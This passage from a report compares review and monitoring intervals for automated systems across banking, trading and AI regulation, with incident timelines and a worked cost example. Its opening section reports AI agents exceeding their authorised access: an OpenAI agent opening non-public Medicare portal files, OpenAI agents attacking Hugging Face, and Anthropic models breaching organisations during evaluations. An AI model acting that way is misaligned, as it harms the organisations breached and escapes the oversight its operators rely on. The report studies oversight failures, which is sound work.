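In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The incident took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Universal Time. The table uses eastern Australian time, and its times come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

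| Date | What happened | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 1.5 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem | 4 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The evidence had existed from the first day, but nobody had looked for it. Government systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

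The most avoidable part of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the incident. Its staff may have needed some of those four weeks to work out what the agent had done, but an early message would have let Services Australia start its own investigation. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

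OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that agency staff were supposed to check every day. The email sat there for almost 36 hours, so staff probably missed it during at least one daily check or skipped the check. Hourly checks could have saved about a day and a half out of nearly three months. Only an automatic block or a checkpoint before the agent acted could have prevented the access.

In another incident, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these breaches therefore went undisclosed for at least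 three months.

### How long the warnings went unheeded

In the two welfare cases and at Metro Bank, people inside government or the bank raised concerns well before anyone stopped or corrected the system.

| Case | Early warning | Stopped, corrected or reported | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | January 2015, from social services officials | November 2019 | 4 years 10 months |
| MiDAS | April 2015 at the latest, from the appeals backlog | August 2015 | At least 4 months |
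| Metro Bank | March 2016, from IT staff | July 2019 | 3 years 4 months |
| OpenAI and Medicare | By 12 August 2026, from OpenAI's own review | 10 September 2026 | At least 29 days |

The people who gave these warnings knew different amounts about the problem. The Australian officials questioned the legal basis of a plan, and Metro Bank's staff were worried about rejected records but didn't know about the date error. OpenAI's security team had found the actual incident. A manager could reasonably have asked for more evidence in the first two cases, but someone then had to gather it. Metro Bank's committee removed the review that could have provided that evidence, because the concern was still unsubstantiated.

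This differs from AXA Rosenberg, where managers concealed an error they knew about. Metro Bank's committee seems to have doubted that the problem was real, so a rule against concealment would not have helped. The bank might have done better to require a named manager to count the missing transactions within 30 days of the first warning, and to keep the item on the agenda until the count was done. For a legal doubt such as the one about Robodebt, the equivalent would be to require written legal advice before the first debt notice went out.

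### Errors that never reach a public report

Incident reports can make long delays look more typical than they are. Suppose organisations find 90 of 100 serious faults after two weeks and correct them quietly, while the other ten last three years and lead to public inquiries. Someone who reads only the inquiry reports will conclude that faults take three years to find, although the average for all 100 is about four months. Faults that nobody has found yet are also missing from the reports, and counting them would raise the average.

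Metro Bank's case includes a few small errors of the kind that usually stay private. In March 2020, the bank compared its account records with those in the monitoring software and found 125 of 374,593 missing. In July, it found 3,135 of about 1.14 million customer records missing. Staff loaded the missing records by hand. These corrections became public only because the FCA was investigating a much larger failure at the bank.

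The same selection affects warnings. The FCA describes what happened to one of the five top risks on the Metro Bank committee's list, the one that proved serious. If the other four came to nothing, the committee's members had some reason to be sceptical of the fifth. To judge how seriously to take a staff warning, an organisation would need its own record of all staff warnings, including false alarms. It would also need to record when each fault began, when someone first reported it and when it ended.

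## What rules require and what institutions report doing

Regulators usually either set a minimum interval for human checks, most often a year, or tell each organisation to choose an interval that suits the risk. US trading rules, for example, require a yearly certification, which Knight Capital's chief executive signed a few months before the firm's faulty router went out of control. US bank regulators moved from the first approach to the second in April 2026.

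### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted".

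According to the OCC (2011), this yearly review could affirm earlier validation work without any new tests. A full validation was more demanding, because it covered the model's design, its performance in use and a comparison of its forecasts with actual outcomes. The OCC considered it good practice to repeat a full validation "at some fixed interval", but didn't specify its length.

Some of the 2011 advice dealt with faults like those in the incident reports. Banks were to verify that data from outside suppliers stayed accurate and complete, which would apply to the invented lender's payroll company. They were to let only approved people change a model's code, and to log every change. If a model's outcomes took years to arrive, banks were to use "early warning" measures from very soon after launch. The OCC also warned that people are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The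 false debts in Australia and Michigan benefited the governments there.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, which has no minimum interval. In the Federal Reserve's words, the "timing, nature, and frequency of validation activities vary" with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, and practical constraints such as limited data. The frequency of monitoring reports depends partly on the model's materiality, which combines the model's purpose with its weight in the bank's decisions. A bank may only need to list a model it considers immaterial and watch for changes that would make the model material. The section on monitoring no longer mentions checking code or the accuracy of outside data.

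SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" just for not following it. Regulators can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found that a bank hadn't reviewed its credit model for three years would therefore have to show that the gap was unsafe or broke a law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year.

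### Faults outside the definition of a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The 2011 definition was wider because it included methods based on mathematical theories and didn't require a model to be complex.

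Many of the faults in the incident reports were in ordinary software of the excluded kinds. The table applies the definition to each fault as if every organisation were a US bank, though most were not.

| Fault | Would SR 26-2 cover it? | Other duties that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Misread incomes at the invented lender | Yes, as an input to a credit model | General standards for sound lending |
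| Commonwealth Bank's zero housing costs | Probably not, if the calculator only did arithmetic | Laws against lending to people who can't repay |
| Knight Capital's old router code | No, it followed fixed rules | Trading rules |
| AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion | Yes, as part of a statistical risk model | Investment advisers' duties to clients |
| Metro Bank's date error | Probably not, as it was in the transfer of data | Money-laundering law |
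| Robodebt's averaged incomes | No, averaging is simple arithmetic | Welfare law |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | No, it was an AI agent | Privacy and computer-crime law |

Some of these answers are debatable. Commonwealth Bank's calculator also used a benchmark for living costs, which is a statistical estimate, so a bank could reasonably classify the calculator as a model. Metro Bank's monitoring software might count as a model even if the program that supplied its data did not.

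There is a practical reason to leave out fixed-rule software. Statistical validation would be a poor way to find most of its errors, whereas a tester can work out the right answer by hand and compare it with the software's answer on the first day. The risk is that nobody is assigned to do this test once the bank decides the software isn't a model.

Most of the other duties in the table concern results. A law against unaffordable loans lets a regulator fine a bank that has made them, but it doesn't specify when the bank must check its calculator. New York State's rule on monitoring for money laundering, known as Part 504, is more specific. It requires banks to make sure data reach the monitoring software completely and accurately, and to certify each year that they comply. A completeness check would have exposed Metro Bank's fault.

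The Federal Reserve leaves the choice of controls for AI agents to each bank's risk management. If a bank replaced a statistical credit model with an agent that reads applications and decides on them, the guidance would therefore no longer cover those decisions. In April 2026 the OCC said the regulators planned to issue a request for information soon on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### Trading rules in the United States and Europe

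SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive "immediate post-trade execution reports". The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

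Software checks every order, and people review the software once a year. A yearly review is reasonable for deciding whether a limit is still the right size, but faulty orders need to be caught much sooner.

Some firms can't show that they did the yearly review properly. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes firms with no inventory of the systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed. FINRA included this in its findings for 2026 and had reported the same problem in 2025.

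FINRA also found firms with no procedure for reversing temporary changes to limits, and firms that relied on several separate control systems without considering them together. Citigroup had similar problems in London before its 2022 incident. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks stop orders, and having a supervisor review the reasons staff give for releasing orders that triggered soft blocks. FINRA doesn't report how many firms had each problem.

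The EU's standards for algorithmic trading also combine fast automatic checks with a yearly review. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm "shall annually perform a self-assessment and validation process". As part of this, the firm must test whether its systems can withstand heavier order flows and market stress, then correct any deficiencies it finds.

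The European Commission also requires real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading or a breach of the firm's limits. Firms must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. For this to work, they must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Knight's staff lacked this kind of information when they saw an unexplained position growing. The Dutch markets regulator AFM has a self-assessment form for firms that covers these duties article by article.

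A companion regulation for trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, requires alerts within "no more than five seconds", and investment firms have the same limit. At the average rate of Citigroup's loss in 2022, five seconds cost about $290,000. The limit applies only to the software that produces the alert. Citigroup's alerts also came within seconds, but the desk that received them didn't escalate them.

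The UK kept the EU regulation after leaving the EU, so Citigroup's London company had to assess itself every year. Even when done on time, such an assessment can miss a setting that isn't listed for review. The company's temporary price threshold went unreviewed for 26 months, long enough for two yearly assessments.

National supervisors in the EU have applied the trading rules differently in areas including pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, according to ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 joint review of pre-trade controls and tries to make supervision more consistent. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the briefing isn't binding, and adds that firms should consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the yearly self-assessment, even though the regulation doesn't mention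 AI.

### British bank models and the EU AI Act

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) combines fixed and variable review intervals in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023). The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Each bank must assess how it manages its models against the principles at least once a year. Banks also sort their models into tiers, and a model's tier affects how often and how thoroughly validators re-examine it.

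The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex rule-based calculations that materially affect decisions, even if they don't count as models. This could cover an overdraft calculator that SR 26-2 would leave out.

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many that judge whether people are creditworthy or eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. Article 72 requires developers to collect and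 analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

None of the three articles sets a general review interval. A developer could put one in the instructions, and the organisations using the system would then have to follow it. Article 73 gives a developer at most 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident to report it to the authorities, and less time for the most serious cases. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare incident, which the Act didn't cover.

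The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt even after those dates.

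Of the rules in the table, only the trading rules set times for automatic checks as well as human ones.

| Rule | Minimum interval for human review | Timing of automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | "at least annually" | None set |
| SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | None set | None set |
| SS1/23 | Yearly for the bank's self-assessment, by tier for each model | None set |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | "no less frequently than annually" | Before each order, with "immediate" reports after trades |
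| EU Regulation 2017/589 | "annually" | Before each order, with alerts within five seconds |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | None set | None set |

Even a yearly review that catches every fault would leave a fault undetected for six months on average. Requiring at least one review a year can limit how long a fault lasts, but it can't replace more frequent checks on a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

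### What institutions say about their monitoring

Institutions publish little about how often they review their systems. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed about 120 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Most firms did not yet have AI agents when they answered, and a firm can describe a system as supervised even if people rarely check it. In most of the agent systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, people still stepped in after at most ten steps.

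The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected more detailed accounts of the problems. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The largest workshop had 157 participants, including academics, outside evaluators and companies that host or use AI models. The report covers AI systems in general but focuses on generative AI.

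Rao and colleagues list "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" as an open question. Participants wondered whether dates or events should prompt a check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A paper in the review asked what should trigger a new evaluation of a model and when an organisation can stop re-evaluating it.

The report describes other problems that help explain why organisations struggle to choose an interval. The formula for the best interval uses the chance that a check finds a fault, but participants often had no reliable set of correct answers to compare the system's output with. Labels from real use can be late or expensive, or never arrive. Participants also asked whether there was a baseline for normal performance, and how far a system should deviate from it before someone reviews it. Some didn't know what their organisation planned to do when a monitor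 found an anomaly.

Participants also said that human reviewers make monitoring more expensive and that qualified people are hard to hire. One said that companies had no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers would pay for them. Another expected most users to ignore automatic requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, so that only unhappy users would reply. Their complaints may still give early warning of faults, but they would be a poor measure of how often the system goes wrong.

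The report records what people said and gives no figures for how many organisations monitor their systems or how often. The organisers invited specialists to the two smaller workshops, so the participants probably knew more about monitoring than the average user of AI. If they were unsure how often to check, other organisations are unlikely to have settled the question.

### Fixed intervals or risk-based timing

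The main argument for risk-based timing is that some models can do far more damage than others. Suppose a bank has 100 models, and each develops a fault once every two years on average. A fault costs $10,000 a day in ten of the models and $100 a day in the other 90. For the table, suppose also that every review finds any fault that is present.

| Schedule | Reviews a year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
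| Every model once a year | 100 | $9.9 million |
| Risky models five times a year, the rest every 1.8 years | 100 | $3.3 million |
| The same, but the bank mistakes five risky models for safe ones | 78 | $10.6 million |
| Risky models five times a year, the rest once a year | 140 | $2.6 million |
| The same, but the bank mistakes five risky models for safe ones | 120 | $6.3 million |

With the same number of reviews, risk-based timing cuts the loss by two-thirds if the bank classifies its models correctly. If the bank misjudges half of the risky ones, it loses more than it would by treating every model alike. Adding a yearly minimum reduces the harm from these mistakes but takes about 40 more reviews a year. If the classification is right, those extra reviews save about $657,000, so each is worth doing if it costs less than about $16,000. The extra reviews are worth more if the bank might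 have misclassified some models.

Under SR 26-2, each bank judges the importance of its own models, and it could realistically rate some too low. A model whose faults nobody has found looks safe, and the people who would have to review it may prefer a lower rating. Knight had little reason to give a high rating to code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The OCC's 2011 guidance also noted that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times. A bank that scheduled its checks using those estimates would then check less often just as it was becoming overconfident.

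A fixed interval is also easier to enforce. An examiner can see within minutes whether a bank reviewed a model in the past year, but needs expert knowledge to judge whether three years is a sensible interval for that model.

Staff who must review every model each year may do so superficially. SR 11-7 allowed a yearly review that only affirmed earlier work, and FINRA has found firms that couldn't list what they had reviewed. If a bank's staff time is fixed, reviewing 90 minor models every year also leaves less time for the ten that could do serious damage. A minimum review frequency doesn't prevent this unless regulators also check the quality of the reviews.

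SR 11-7 called for yearly reviews and for validation after material changes to a model, and SR 26-2 lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect timing. A yearly review date would still matter for changes the bank doesn't know about, such as the payroll company's switch to yearly figures.

### Whether oversight duties can protect flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. The others ask for human discretion or for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that requiring human oversight could make matters worse if it lets an organisation feel justified in using a bad algorithm.

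These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most research shows they can't do this reliably, so human review does little to make a faulty algorithm safe. Human review does make the algorithm easier to justify in public and, under some of these laws, legal to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision.

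Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, give evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get public review and approval. He thinks agencies shouldn't use algorithms that are untrustworthy or violate fundamental rights, even with a person involved. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms altogether or let them decide alone.

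Michigan's fraud findings support his concern, since many wrong accusations got through even when an investigator handled the case.

The EDPS agrees with much of the criticism. It warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be a way to avoid responsibility. One of its examples is the algorithm that set school exam grades in the UK in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. In another example, police officers in Durham, England, made the final decision about suspects but often followed a computer's estimate of how likely each suspect was to reoffend.

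Unlike Green, the EDPS focuses on making oversight work, for instance by giving operators enough time to react and the authority to override the system. It also says an organisation should treat a system as making the decisions itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Under such a rule, having an employee approve everything would no longer exempt an agency from laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions.

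The laboratory experiments also give some reason to think Green's first claim is too pessimistic. People missed more faults under some working conditions than others, and several remedies improved detection. Green's proposal allows for such improvement, since an agency could plant errors and publish the share its staff caught. The practical disagreement is mostly about whether an agency should have to prove its oversight works before using the system.

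Green's criticism applies to people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. A validator who tests a model once a year has more time and a large set of results to compare. But a yearly certificate can create the same false confidence, as it may have done at Knight.

Public approval before launch also can't catch every fault. It could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging only if officials had disclosed the method, which they didn't do even in their proposal to cabinet. Equifax introduced its test code on a server that was already in use, so an agency would still need checks after launch to catch faults like that.
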